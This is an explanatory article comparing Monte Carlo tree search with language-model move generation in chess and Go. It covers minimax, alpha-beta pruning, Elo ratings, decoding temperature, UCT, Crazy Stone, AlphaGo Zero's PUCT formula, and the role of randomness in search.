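# Monte Carlo tree search and language models as game players: randomness, search, and what each can guarantee

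## What is the difference between searching for a move and generating one?

Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) is a family of algorithms that choose a move in a game by simulating many continuations and storing the results in a tree. A large language model is a neural network that has learned from very large amounts of text to predict what comes next. Given the record of an unfinished chess game, it can continue the record with a move. Both can therefore play chess or the board game Go. Randomness doesn't distinguish them, because both are usually considered random. "Monte Carlo" is the usual name for methods that rely on random sampling, and a chatbot can give two different answers to the same question.

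### A game small enough to solve

In a simple version of the game Nim, four counters lie on a table. Two players, First and Second, take turns removing one or two counters, and whoever takes the last counter wins.

A *position* (or *state*) is all the information needed to determine what may happen next under the rules. In this game, that means the number of counters left and whose turn it is. In chess, it includes facts the board doesn't show, such as whether a king still has the right to castle. A *legal move* is one the rules allow in the position, so with one counter left, taking two is illegal. A *rules engine* is ordinary code that stores the position, lists the legal moves, applies a move and detects the end of the game. For Nim, it would be a few lines long.

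In *A Survey of Monte Carlo Tree Search Methods*, Browne, Powley and colleagues (2012) describe games in general using much the same parts: a set of states, some of them terminal, a set of actions, a function that gives the next state, a rule for whose turn it is, and a payoff for each player. They class chess and Go as combinatorial games, in which two players take turns, both see the whole position, one player's gain is the other's loss, and the rules involve no chance. Any randomness in a game of chess therefore comes from the players.

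A *game tree* has the current position at its root and a branch for every legal move, then a branch for every reply, and so on to the end. Here is the whole tree for four counters, with +1 for a win by First and −1 for a win by Second:

```
4 left, First to move                       +1
├─ take 1: 3 left, Second to move           +1
│  ├─ take 1: 2 left, First to move         +1
│  │  ├─ take 1: 1 left, Second to move     −1
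│  │  │  └─ take 1: Second wins             −1
│  │  └─ take 2: First wins                 +1
│  └─ take 2: 1 left, First to move         +1
│     └─ take 1: First wins                 +1
└─ take 2: 2 left, Second to move           −1
   ├─ take 1: 1 left, First to move         +1
   │  └─ take 1: First wins                 +1
   └─ take 2: Second wins                   −1
```

We can solve the game by working back from its final positions. A player who faces one or two counters takes them all and wins. A player who faces three must leave one or two, and so loses. First therefore wins from four counters by taking one and leaving three. Each position's value is the highest among the positions one move later if First is to move, and the lowest if Second is. This is the *minimax value*, the outcome when both sides play perfectly from there on. For four counters it is +1.

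Policies and value functions are ways of judging a position without going through the whole tree. A *policy* is a rule or network that gives each move in a position a probability. Tossing a coin to choose between taking one counter and two is a policy, though a poor one. A *value function* is a rule or network that estimates the result of a position. This version of Nim has a perfect value function: the player to move loses exactly when the number of counters is a multiple of three. Chess has no known rule like this, so chess programs use estimates.

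### Searching without random numbers

The game tree of chess is too large to search completely. *A Review of Game-Tree Pruning* (Marsland, 1986) gives an average of about 35 moves per position. At that rate, looking four half-moves ahead (two moves by each side) leads to about 1.5 million positions, and looking eight ahead leads to more than two trillion. A program therefore stops at some depth, applies its value function to the positions it has reached, and passes those estimates up the tree as if they were results. The simplest value function just counts the pieces on each side, and better ones also account for features such as pawn structure.

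Alpha-beta search, the classic way to reduce this work, returns the same value as the full minimax calculation to the same depth but skips branches that cannot affect the answer. Suppose that in the Nim game a program has already worked out that taking one counter is worth +1 to First. It then looks at taking two, and the first reply it tries, where Second takes one, also leads to +1. Second will pick the lowest value available, so taking two is worth +1 at most. Since that cannot improve on taking one, the program can ignore Second's other reply, having looked at four of the five ends of the tree. *The Tree Prune (TP) Algorithm* (Hart and Edwards, 1961), an early MIT memo on the method, gives a larger example in which the search examines 27 of the 40 positions in the tree, including 16 of the 27 end positions. The saving depends heavily on the order in which the program tries the moves.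 With b moves in every position and a depth of n half-moves, where n is even, the full calculation visits bⁿ end positions. If the best move always comes first, alpha-beta visits only 2b^(n/2) − 1. For chess at four half-moves, that is 2,449 end positions instead of 1.5 million, and it lets a program look almost twice as deep for the same effort. The search requires no random numbers, so with the same position, depth and move order, the program returns the same move every time.

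The repeatable move can still be a bad one. Marsland gives an example in which Black is bound to lose the queen but can delay the loss by giving up pawns. A program that searches eight half-moves ahead may score the position as if giving up four pawns had saved the queen, because the capture now lies just beyond its search depth. Marsland calls this the horizon effect, and all chess programs of the time suffered from it to some degree.

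### Measuring how well a player plays

The usual measure of playing strength is the *Elo rating*, which takes its name from the physicist and chess master Arpad Elo. Elo (1978), in *The Rating of Chessplayers, Past and Present*, describes it as a system in which differences in rating convert into scoring probabilities, and the other way round. If A has rating R_A and B has rating R_B, the now common form of the formula gives A's expected score as

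E_A = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)),

where a win counts as 1, a draw as ½ and a loss as 0. Equal ratings give 0.5. A lead of 200 points gives about 0.76, and the official table of the international chess federation, FIDE (2023), has the same figure for gaps of 198 to 206 points. A lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one, or an expected score of about 0.91. The expected score is not the chance of winning, since a player could reach 0.76 by winning 52% of the games and drawing the rest.

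After a game, A's rating changes by K × (S − E_A), where S is the actual score and K sets how much ratings change. FIDE uses a K of 40 for newcomers and 10 for players who have reached 2400. If two equally rated players with a K of 10 play, the winner gains 5 points and the loser drops 5.

The Elo formula predicts results fairly well. Berg, in *Statistical Analysis of the Elo Rating System in Chess*, tested it on about 2.1 million games between people rated at least 2000 and nearly 100,000 games between chess programs rated above 2900. In both, the main error came from the advantage of moving first, which the formula leaves out. That advantage was worth about 35 points to people and 39 to programs. In mismatched games, the weaker player did somewhat better than predicted when the players were human, and somewhat worse when they were programs.

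A rating is calculated only from results, so it can be applied to any player, however that player chooses its moves. But it has meaning only relative to the pool of opponents behind it. A rating of 1800 on a chess website and a FIDE rating of 1800 are different measurements, and a language model's chess rating means little unless you know who or what it played.

### Generating a move as text

A language model works on *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, treat the model as a black box that takes in a sequence of tokens and outputs a probability for every possible next token. Inside, the network first gives each possible next token a score, called a logit. Softmax then turns the scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of all the results. A separate procedure,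 *decoding*, picks one token from this distribution and adds it to the text, which goes back into the network to produce the next token. Decoding that picks each token at random according to these probabilities is called *autoregressive sampling*.

In chess, given the text "1. e4 e5 2.", a trained model would likely put much of its probability on tokens that begin a common second move, such as "Nf3". It generates one or more tokens to complete the move, without calling a rules engine or trying the move out to see how the opponent could reply. The model is in effect a policy, although it assigns probabilities to pieces of text rather than to a list of legal moves.

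*Temperature* controls how random the choice of token is. Before applying softmax, the program divides every score by a number τ, the temperature. Jurafsky and Martin illustrate this with the phrase "So long and thanks for" and an imaginary vocabulary of only four words:

| Next word | τ = 0.1 | τ = 0.5 | τ = 1 | τ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| all | 0.95 | 0.59 | 0.44 | 0.27 |
| the | 0.05 | 0.32 | 0.33 | 0.26 |
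| your | 0 | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.24 |
| that | 0 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.23 |

A high temperature makes the words almost equally likely, and a low one concentrates nearly all the probability on the most likely word. *Greedy decoding* always takes the most probable token. It is also called temperature zero because it is the limit as the temperature approaches zero. Jurafsky and Martin note that it is deterministic: the same model with the same preceding text always produces the same continuation. But lowering the temperature does not improve the model. *On Applications of Natural Language Processing and Artificial Intelligence in Intelligent Tutoring* (2026) explains that temperature affects only how decoding uses the distribution, not what the model has learned. If the model's most probable move is a blunder, greedy decoding will play it every time.

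The possible texts form a tree, as the possible games do, because any token could follow any other. Greedy decoding follows a single path and can miss the most probable text. Suppose one opening token has probability 0.6 and its best continuation 0.5, while another has probability 0.4 and its best continuation 0.9. Greedy decoding picks the first token and produces a text of probability 0.30, although the second would have led to one of probability 0.36. *Alice's Adventures in a Differentiable Wonderland* (2024), a textbook on neural networks, gives beam search as the common remedy, which keeps several partial texts at once and compares them. This is a real search, but it looks for probable text rather than strong moves. If most people fall for a certain trap in the opening, the most probable continuation may well be to fall for it.

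### Randomness and search are separate questions

To call a player "stochastic" or "deterministic" is to say whether it draws random numbers. This leaves open whether it examines alternative moves and compares their consequences. The two questions together give four combinations:

| | Compares the consequences of moves | No explicit comparison |
|---|---|---|
| **No random numbers** | Alpha-beta search | Language model with greedy decoding |
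| **Random numbers** | MCTS with random playouts | Language model with sampling |

A *playout* is a game played quickly to its end, often with random moves, to estimate the value of a position. The Nim game shows how random playouts can help find a good move. If First takes one counter and both sides then move at random, First wins three quarters of the time. If First takes two, First wins half the time. The better move has the better average, which the program discovers by trying both. MCTS does this selectively, growing a tree that steers later simulations toward promising moves. Kocsis and Szepesvári tested an early form of it on artificial game trees in *Bandit based Monte-Carlo Planning*. It settled on the correct move after about as many end positions as alpha-beta, which uses no random numbers. Random sampling alone was not enough, as it kept choosing wrong moves at a significant rate.

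A program's randomness can also be changed without changing whether it searches. If an alpha-beta program chooses at random between moves it has found to be equally good, its play becomes random but its search stays the same. Setting a language model's temperature to zero makes its moves repeatable, but the model still does not compare moves.

The right-hand column of the table fits less well for models that write out long reasoning before they answer. Such a model might write that a knight move loses a piece to a pawn advance, consider a bishop move instead, and then play it. The model still generates tokens one at a time, greedily or by sampling, but the text now contains alternatives and their consequences. Whether this counts as search depends on whether the lines it follows are legal, whether its judgments of them are sound, and whether the final move really depends on them. The decoding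 loop checks none of this. A network might also look ahead in its internal calculations without writing any of it down. "No explicit comparison" therefore describes the decoding loop, not necessarily what the model itself computes.

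## How does Monte Carlo tree search choose a move?

Monte Carlo tree search came out of attempts to write programs that play Go. In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on the crossing points of a grid, normally 19 by 19. A connected group of stones is removed when it has no empty point next to it, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. By 1997 Deep Blue, a chess program that used alpha-beta search, could beat the world champion. Go programs that used similar methods were still losing to amateurs years later.

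### Why alpha-beta search failed in Go

Go is usually said to be hard for computers because of its size. *The Grand Challenge of Computer Go* (Gelly, Schoenauer and colleagues, 2012) gives about 200 possible moves per turn, more than five times as many as in chess, and a typical game length of about 300 turns, compared with 57 in chess. At 200 moves per turn, looking four half-moves ahead leads to 1.6 billion positions.

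But size can't be the whole explanation, because chess methods also failed at Go on a 9 by 9 board. Coulom's *Efficient Selectivity and Backup Operators in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (2006) notes that this smaller game has fewer legal positions than chess and a similar number of moves per position. Go programs lacked a good value function. A chess program can search until no captures are pending and then count the pieces. Most Go positions remain unsettled even when neither side can capture anything, so the search has no natural place to stop. Gelly and Silver's *Monte-Carlo Tree Search and Rapid Action Value Estimation in Computer Go* (2011) also calls counting material "next to worthless in Go", and the effect of a stone may become clear only 50 or 100 moves later. Programmers tried to make up for this with databases of thousands of hand-entered patterns. After some 30 years of such work,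 the programs judged positions about as well as a weak amateur.

### Judging a move by random games

A finished game of Go is much easier to score than an unfinished one. *Monte Carlo Go* (Brügmann, 1993) therefore proposed playing many random games from the current position to the end, scoring them, and choosing the move with the best average result. Brügmann's program, Gobble, had the rules of Go and almost no other knowledge. The main exception was a ban on filling in a group's last two protected spaces, since random players would otherwise keep destroying their own safe groups. After 10,000 random games from an empty 9 by 9 board, the averages were about 5 points for moves near the center and between 1 and 3 for most moves on the edge. Human beginners also learn that opening near the center is better than opening on the edge.

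Gobble's games were only partly random. The program kept a list of moves for each player, ordered by average result, and followed the lists with some random swaps. It made fewer swaps as the games went on, an idea Brügmann took from simulated annealing, an optimization method modeled on the slow cooling of metals. Gobble played at about 25 kyu, slightly better than someone who had just learned the game. Kyu ranks go from 30 or more for a beginner down to 1 as a player improves, after which dan ranks count up.

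An accurate estimate took many games, because the error in an average shrinks with the square root of the number of games. Halving the error takes four times as many games. Brügmann estimated that if results vary by 100 points, finding a move's value to within one point takes about 10,000 games. The home computer running Gobble needed about a minute to play several hundred. Coulom (2007) recalls in *Monte-Carlo Tree Search in Crazy Stone* that other programmers did not take the idea seriously at the time. A group in Paris took it up again from about 2000.

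Gelly and colleagues explain that the average result of random games separates positions that are easy to win from those that are hard to win. If Black wins most random games from a position, then Black probably has many ways to win it. This average is useful against opponents who make mistakes, but it can differ greatly from the minimax value.

Suppose a player is choosing between moves X and Y. The opponent has ten possible replies to X, of which one wins for the opponent and nine lose. Move Y wins 60% of playouts whatever the reply. A random opponent misses the winning reply to X nine times in ten, so random playouts rate X at 90% and Y at 60%. The program plays X, and any competent opponent finds the winning reply. More playouts would not help, because they would only make the 90% estimate more precise. *The Monte-Carlo Revolution in Go* (Coulom, 2009) gives an extreme version of the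 problem, a position in which one move wins at once and all the others lose at once.

### Growing a tree one simulation at a time

To deal with the refutation, a program has to keep a separate record for each reply and use those records to decide which replies to examine further. Several programs combined playouts with some form of tree before 2006. That year, Coulom's program Crazy Stone and Kocsis and Szepesvári's algorithm UCT ("UCB applied to trees") both did so one simulation at a time, and Coulom named the method Monte Carlo tree search.

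Each simulation has four steps. *Selection* starts at the root, the current position, and goes down the tree by repeatedly taking the move with the highest score until it reaches a position with an untried legal move. *Expansion* plays one untried move and adds the resulting position to the tree as a new node. A *playout* continues from there to the end of the game without adding more nodes. *Backup* then updates the record of every node from the new one back to the root. Here "simulation" means all four steps, but many papers, including the survey by Browne and colleagues, use it for the playout alone.

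A node needs only a few pieces of data: the position, the move that led to it, the number of simulations that have passed through it (N), and the total of their results (W). W/N is then its average result. In a two-player game, each node can count results for the player who moved into it, so a win for First adds 1 to W in nodes that First moved into and 0 in nodes that Second moved into. The whole procedure fits in a few lines:

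```
create a root node for the current position

repeat until time runs out:
    node = root

    # selection
    while the game is not over at node
          and every legal move at node has a child:
        node = the child with the highest
               W/N + c * sqrt(ln(parent's N) / N)

    # expansion
    if the game is not over at node:
        play an untried legal move
        add the new position as a child
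        node = that child

    # playout
    play random legal moves from node to the end
    record the winner

    # backup
    for node and each of its ancestors:
        N = N + 1
        W = W + result for the player who moved into it

play the move from the root with the highest N
```

In the four-counter Nim game, neither of First's moves has a node at the start, so the first simulation adds a node for taking one counter, which leaves three. Suppose that in the playout Second takes two and First takes the last one. The new node now has one win in one visit. The second simulation adds a node for taking two counters. Second takes the remaining two and wins, so this node has no wins in one visit. In the third simulation, both moves have nodes and equal bonuses, so selection chooses the one with the win. This leads to the position with three counters, where Second has untried moves, and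 the simulation adds a node for Second taking one. First then takes the last two and wins. First's opening move now has two wins in two visits, and Second's reply has no wins in one visit.

Since each simulation usually adds one node, the tree grows unevenly. It can be many moves deep along a promising line and only one move deep elsewhere, whereas a basic alpha-beta search goes to the same depth everywhere except in the branches it prunes. Browne and colleagues also stress that the method is "anytime", meaning that a program can stop at any point and still have a move to play, because the counts are updated after every simulation. An alpha-beta program that deepens its search in stages has to complete another full level to update its result.

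The playouts don't have to be uniformly random. The Go program MoGo, which brought UCT to Go in 2006, followed four rules in order of priority. If the opponent's last move threatened to capture some stones, MoGo played a move to save them. Otherwise it looked for a few simple patterns next to that move, then for any stones it could capture. It played at random only when none of these rules produced a move. Later programs such as AlphaZero replaced playouts with a neural network's estimate of the new position.

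### Deciding which move to try next

Selection has to divide a limited number of simulations among the moves. Always choosing the move with the best average could let one unlucky playout rule out a good move for the rest of the search, while trying all moves equally often would use most of the simulations on bad ones. Statisticians had long studied the same problem as the multi-armed bandit, in which a gambler chooses among slot machines with unknown average payouts and wants to lose as little as possible while finding out which is best.

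Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer (2002), in *Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem*, proposed a simple rule, UCB1, for payouts between 0 and 1. The gambler plays every machine once and from then on picks the machine with the highest value of

average result + √(2 ln N / n),

where N is the total number of plays and n is the number of plays of that machine. "UCB" stands for upper confidence bound. The second term is a bonus for uncertainty, so the sum is an optimistic guess at how good the machine could really be. If the guess is right, the gambler gains. If it's wrong, further plays bring the guess down. Auer and colleagues proved that the expected number of plays of any inferior machine is at most 8 ln N / Δ² plus a small constant, where Δ is the difference between its average payout and the best one. For a difference of 0.2 and 10,000 plays, that comes to fewer than 1,850.

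UCT treats every position in the tree as a separate bandit problem, with the legal moves as the machines and the results of simulations as the payouts. The score of a move is

average result + c √(ln N / n),

where N now counts visits to the position, n counts visits to the move, and c sets the strength of the bonus. Setting c = √2 gives UCB1. Slot machines don't change while the gambler plays them, but the average result of a move does drift as the tree below it grows and play there improves. Kocsis and Szepesvári had to extend the theory to cover this drift, and showed that with a suitable constant the search still settles on a minimax move if it runs long enough.

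Suppose a position has three legal moves, the search has run 20 simulations from it, and c = √2:

| Move | Wins / visits | Average | Bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 / 10 | 0.60 | 0.77 | 1.37 |
| B | 4 / 7 | 0.57 | 0.93 | 1.50 |
| C | 1 / 3 | 0.33 | 1.41 | 1.75 |

The next simulation tries C, even though it has the worst record, because three visits are too few to judge it by. If C loses, its record becomes 1 in 4 and its score drops to 1.48, so the search tries B next, which is still at 1.50. If C wins, its score is 1.73 and the search tries it again. While a move isn't being tried, its bonus rises slowly, because ln N keeps growing and the move's own n stays the same, so the search never stops trying any move entirely.

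The choice of c matters a good deal, since with the same records c = 0.5 would select B and c = 0.1 would select A. Published formulas also define the constant differently, so values are hard to carry over from one paper to another. Kocsis and Szepesvári write the bonus as 2C_p √(ln N / n), while Browne and colleagues include an extra factor of 2 under the root. With the usual C_p = 1/√2, c is √2 in the first formula and 2 in the second. In practice, programmers tune c by playing test games.

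The best value for MoGo turned out to be zero, because the program had another source of information about neglected moves. UCT keeps a separate average for each move in each position, so it needs many simulations before those averages are reliable. MoGo also kept a rougher average for each move over all the simulations in which the same player made that move at any later point. Brügmann had used this shortcut in Gobble, and it suits Go because a good point on the board often stays good while play continues elsewhere. In an example from Gelly and Silver, a move lost both simulations that began with it but won three of the five in which it appeared at any time. MoGo relied mostly on the rough average at first and shifted to the normal one as visits built up. With 3,000 simulations per move, this raised its winning rate against GNU Go, a free traditional program, from 24% to between 50% and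 60%. Every simulation now updated the estimates for many moves at once, so MoGo no longer needed a bonus to make it try them.

### How the tree finds the refutation

With a tree, the search no longer treats the opponent's replies to X as equally likely. It chooses them by the same rule as every other move, but scores them by the opponent's results. The refutation has an average of 1 for the opponent and the other nine replies have an average of 0, so after trying each reply once, the search goes back to the refutation. The bonus still sends it to the losing replies from time to time. With c = √2, and assuming that every playout after a reply gives the correct result, the visits work out as follows:

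| Simulations through X's replies | To the refutation | To the other nine | X's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 9 | 90% |
| 100 | 55 | 45 | 45% |
| 1,000 | 901 | 99 | 10% |
| 10,000 | 9,847 | 153 | 1.5% |

After about 60 of these simulations, X's average falls below Y's 60% and stays there. Selection at the root then starts to favor Y, so in practice X would get far fewer than 10,000 simulations unless the search ran for a very long time. The program needs no prior information about the refutation. It still estimates X by a plain average, but different games now go into that average.

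Real refutations are often harder to find. If a refutation requires several exact moves, random playouts will usually miss the later ones, and the first move will look like a failure until the tree is deep enough to contain the rest. Crazy Stone had this weakness in practice. Most of its losses to GNU Go came from long forced sequences that GNU Go found easily, while its wins came from evaluating the whole board better.

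### Averaging or taking the best

The table also shows a drawback of averaging. X loses to the opponent's best reply, yet its average after 100 simulations is still 45%, because every visit to a reply that loses for the opponent counts in X's favor. Minimax would ignore those visits and give X the value of the opponent's best reply. A program could do the same in its backup step, but early in the search this would cause a different error. When a position has dozens of moves and each has had only a few playouts, the move with the highest average is likely to be the one with the luckiest playouts, and its average will be too high.

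Coulom measured both errors in Crazy Stone. The program searched 1,500 positions from games it had played against itself, with 524,288 simulations for each. Coulom then compared the value that each method gave after some number of simulations with a reference value taken after twice as many. Crazy Stone's results were scores rather than wins and losses, so the typical (root-mean-square) errors here are in points on a 9 by 9 board:

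| Simulations | Average | Best move's value | Coulom's mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 6.44 | 41.70 | 5.29 |
| 2,048 | 4.38 | 6.72 | 2.63 |
| 16,384 | 2.34 | 2.45 | 2.10 |
| 262,144 | 1.85 | 1.49 | 1.39 |

After 128 simulations, taking the best move's value overestimated the position by 37 points on average, on a board with only 81 points, while averaging underestimated it by about 3. Taking the best value became more accurate than averaging only after about 65,000 simulations. The mixture did best at nearly every stage, though the comparison somewhat favors it because Coulom also used it to calculate the reference values.

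The mixture is a weighted mean of the position's average and the value of its best move, with some special rules for when the best-scoring move is not the most visited. The best move's value is weighted by the number of simulations that move has had. On a 9 by 9 board, the average starts with a weight of 162, so after 100 simulations of the best move, that move's value has 100/262 of the total weight, or 38%. Once the position has had more than 1,296 simulations, the average's weight grows in proportion to their number. At 10,000 simulations it is 1,250, so if 8,000 of them went to the best move, that move's value has 86% of the total weight. The backed-up value therefore moves from averaging towards minimax as simulations accumulate. Coulom found the formula by experiment, adjusting it until the value after a given number of simulations matched the value after twice as many.

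Crazy Stone also differed from UCT in how it selected moves. It drew them at random, giving each a weight based on its estimated probability of being better than the current best move. If the best move has an estimated value μ₀ with variance σ₀², and move i has μᵢ with variance σᵢ², the weight of move i is

exp(−2.4 (μ₀ − μᵢ) / √(2(σ₀² + σᵢ²))) + εᵢ.

A move that looks much worse gets a small weight, unless its value is still very uncertain. The last term keeps every weight above zero and is larger for moves that threaten a capture. Some earlier Monte Carlo programs permanently discarded unpromising moves. Coulom thought this was dangerous in a tree, because a move can look bad until the search finds a strong follow-up to it.

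Crazy Stone won a six-round online tournament in 2006, a result that Coulom attributed largely to luck. Its longer matches are better evidence of its strength. It won 61% of 100 games against Indigo, an earlier Monte Carlo program. Against GNU Go, a stronger program, it won 25% of games with four minutes per game, 32% with eight and 36% with sixteen. Before 2006, the strongest traditional programs ranked about 6 kyu on a popular Go server. Gelly and colleagues reported in 2012 that Zen, a program using MCTS, had reached 4 dan on the full board, among the top 5% of the server's ranked players.

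By 2007 Coulom was describing Crazy Stone with the UCT rule and a plain average instead of the mixed backup. Gelly and Silver report that averaging proved the most robust choice in Go and other games. A well-tuned selection rule also makes the mixture less necessary, because the average approaches the best move's value as that move takes up a growing share of the simulations.

### Picking the move to play

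When time runs out, the program no longer needs the bonus and must choose a single move. Most programs play the move with the most visits, though Kocsis and Szepesvári's original algorithm returned the one with the highest average. Browne and colleagues list two other options. The program can keep searching until one move has both the most visits and the highest average, or it can choose the move with the best pessimistic estimate, which is its average minus an allowance for uncertainty.

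The most visited move usually also has the highest average. When another move has a higher average, it has had fewer visits, so its exploration bonus is also larger and its UCT score must be higher than that of the most visited move. The search was therefore about to examine it further when time ran out. Its lead may be real, or it may come from a few lucky playouts that more simulations would have corrected. The most visited move is safer because it must have scored well over much of the search to receive so many visits. Coulom used the same reasoning in Crazy Stone's backup, where the value of a move with fewer simulations could not simply replace that of a move with more.

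When the most visited move did not also have the highest average, the Go program Erica kept running simulations, which raised its winning rate against GNU Go from 47% to 55%.

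## What is random in Monte Carlo tree search, and does it need to be?

In the basic search described above, only the playouts need random numbers. Later programs dropped the random playouts but brought in chance elsewhere, partly to make their training games more varied. These are the main places where it can enter:

| Source of chance | Purpose | Can a program do without it? |
|---|---|---|
| Moves in playouts | Estimating a position from many different games | Yes, with a good enough value function |
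| Ties and the order of untried moves | Not always favoring the first move on the list | Yes, with a fixed order |
| Dice or shuffled cards | Part of the game itself | No |
| Noise added to the policy at the root | Making training games try neglected moves | Yes, outside training |
| Temperature in the final choice | Making training games differ | Yes, by playing the most visited move |
| Random rotation of the board | Evening out a network's errors | Yes, by always using the same orientation |
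| Timing of parallel threads | None; it is a side effect of running faster | Yes, but the search slows down |

A computer normally produces its "random" numbers from a formula and a starting number, called a seed. With the same seed, a single-threaded program repeats all its playouts exactly. Ties are even easier to deal with, because a fixed rule can settle them. In *Super-Exponential Regret for UCT, AlphaGo and Variants*, Orseau and Munos (2024) analyze a search with two moves in each position and settle every tie in favor of the same move.

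A backgammon program, by contrast, has to prepare for every roll of the dice. Stochastic MuZero, one of the programs covered in *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), handles this with "afterstates", the positions after a player has moved but before the dice or cards take effect. In card games with hidden hands, a program can guess several complete deals and search a separate tree for each. *Dynamic Resource Allocation for Ensemble Determinization MCTS* (2026) compares ways of dividing simulations among these trees, such as giving more to those in which the two most visited moves are still close.

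Thread timing is harder to control than other sources of randomness because it does not depend on the seed. When several threads search the same tree, each one reads visit counts that the others are changing, and small hardware delays affect which result arrives first. A program that stops after a fixed time may also complete a different number of simulations on each run. Gelly and colleagues note that parallel search also usually plays worse than serial search with the same number of simulations, because simulations that run at the same time can't use each other's results.

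### The selection rule is deterministic

In the earlier example with moves A, B and C, each move's UCT score depended on its average, its visit count, the position's visit count and the constant c. Anyone who repeats the calculation with the same numbers will choose C. The search as a whole is unpredictable only because random playouts produced those numbers.

If the program replaces playouts with a fixed evaluation and settles ties in a fixed order, repeating a search builds the same tree. The first simulation gives the same result in every run, so the second always starts from the same counts and is also the same in every run, and so on for the rest. *Accelerating Monte-Carlo Tree Search with Optimized Posterior Policies* (Frankston and Howard, 2026) writes out AlphaZero's search in 24 lines of pseudocode, none of which draws a random number.

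A program can still select moves at random if its designer wants it to, as the first version of Crazy Stone did.

### Playouts as measurements

A playout is a noisy measurement of a position. If a player wins a share p of all random games from there, one playout gives 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. The average of N independent playouts has a standard error of

√(p(1 − p) / N).

For an even position, the standard error of the average result is 0.05 after 100 playouts and 0.005 after 10,000. About 95% of such averages fall within two standard errors of the true value, so 10,000 playouts estimate it to within about 0.01. Coulom gave the same figure in 2007.

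The random numbers are only a way to estimate this average with less computation. In the Nim game, a program could calculate First's three-quarters chance of winning after taking one counter without playing any random games. It would add the ½ chance that Second takes two to the ¼ chance that Second takes one and First then takes both remaining counters. Go has far too many continuations to add up like this, so a program samples them.

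Playing a single game from each position with the best fixed policy available is an unreliable way to evaluate the position. Gelly and colleagues give the example of a policy that finds the best move in 90% of positions. If its errors are independent, it has a 12% chance of getting through 20 moves without one. A fixed policy also repeats the same game every time, so a mistake in that game spoils the estimate however often the program runs it. Random variation spreads the playouts over many games with different mistakes. For the same reason, a stronger playout policy can make the whole program weaker if it is too predictable. Gelly and colleagues credit Abramson, in 1990, with being the first to consider adding noise to games that contain no chance.

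### From playouts to a value network

DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo used both playouts and a value function. The version that beat the European champion Fan Hui in October 2015 had two neural networks. Its policy network, trained first on the moves of human experts, narrowed the search to promising moves. Its value network estimated who would win from a new position, and the program combined this estimate with the result of a fast playout. In March 2016, a later version beat Lee Sedol, who had won 18 international titles, by four games to one.

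AlphaGo Zero, published in October 2017, has no playouts. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, describes a single network that takes in the position and outputs a probability for each move and a value. When a simulation reaches a new position, the program evaluates it once with the network and backs up the value. The network began with random parameters and learned only from games the program played against itself. After three days of training, AlphaGo Zero beat the version that had defeated Lee Sedol by 100 games to 0, using 4 of Google's specialized chips against its opponent's 48. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) introduced AlphaZero, which applied the same approach to chess and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess.

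These results show that a program can play superhuman Go without playouts, but not that removing them made it stronger. AlphaGo Zero also had a better network and a different training method. AlphaGo Master, the program most similar to it, had the same network design and search algorithm but kept playouts and used human games and hand-designed inputs. A larger AlphaGo Zero, trained for 40 days, beat Master 89 games to 11, and any of these differences could have contributed.

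Unlike a playout, a value network usually gives the same answer each time it evaluates the same position. Repeating the evaluation can't reduce its error, so the search has to correct it by looking further ahead. AlphaGo Zero reintroduced some randomness by rotating or reflecting the board at random before each evaluation. The rules of Go are the same in all eight resulting versions of a position, but the network's errors can differ slightly between them, so mixing versions helps the errors average out. Chess doesn't allow this, since pawns move in only one direction and castling differs on the two sides.

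### The PUCT formula

AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero select moves inside the tree with PUCT, a rule that adds the network's policy to the exploration bonus. In position s, the score of move a is

Q(s, a) + c · P(s, a) · √N(s) / (1 + N(s, a)).

- Q(s, a) is the average value of the simulations that have gone through the move, from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win. AlphaGo Zero sets it to 0 for a move it has not tried.
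- P(s, a) is the *prior*, the probability that the policy network gives the move before any search.
- N(s) is the total number of visits to all the moves in the position. Its square root makes the bonus of a neglected move grow as the search continues.
- N(s, a) is the number of visits to this move. Each visit reduces the bonus, and the added 1 keeps the score finite for an untried move.
- c sets the strength of the bonus, as in UCT.

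Here is an example with 100 visits and c = 1:

| Move | Prior | Visits | Average value | Bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.600 | 70 | 0.20 | 0.08 | 0.28 |
| B | 0.300 | 28 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| C | 0.099 | 2 | −0.10 | 0.33 | 0.23 |
| D | 0.001 | 0 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The next simulation tries A. Move D still has no visits, whereas UCT would have tried every move once before comparing them. On an empty Go board that takes 361 simulations, and the search would need nearly as many again at each position it reached. PUCT lets the search go deep along the likeliest moves straight away, but it depends on the network to identify them. If the best score stayed near 0.25, the search would not try D until the position had about 62,500 visits. It could therefore leave a brilliant move unexamined if the network gave that move a very low probability, and repeating the search would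 not help, because the rule would skip the same move every time.

### Noise and temperature in training

This is a serious problem during training, which depends on exposing the network's mistakes. Another, simpler problem is that a fully deterministic program playing itself from the starting position will produce the same game every time until its network changes. AlphaGo Zero played 25,000 games between updates of the player, and 25,000 copies of one game would have been of very little use for training.

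It used two kinds of randomness to avoid this. At the root of each search, it replaced the network's prior p with

P = 0.75p + 0.25η,

where η is a random set of probabilities, one for each move, drawn from a Dirichlet distribution. With the setting that AlphaGo Zero used, most of the random weight falls on a small share of the moves. If D's share of the noise were 0.2, its prior would rise from 0.001 to about 0.051 and its score in the table from 0.01 to 0.51, well above A's. The search would then examine D, and if it turned out to be a bad move, its average would fall and the search would leave it again.

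The second kind was temperature, which here applies to visit counts instead of a language model's scores. The program played each move with probability proportional to N^(1/τ), where N is the number of visits and τ is the temperature. At τ = 1, moves with 70, 28 and 2 visits have probabilities of 70%, 28% and 2%. As τ approaches zero, the probability of the most visited move approaches 100%. AlphaGo Zero used τ = 1 for the first 30 moves of each training game and a value close to zero after that.

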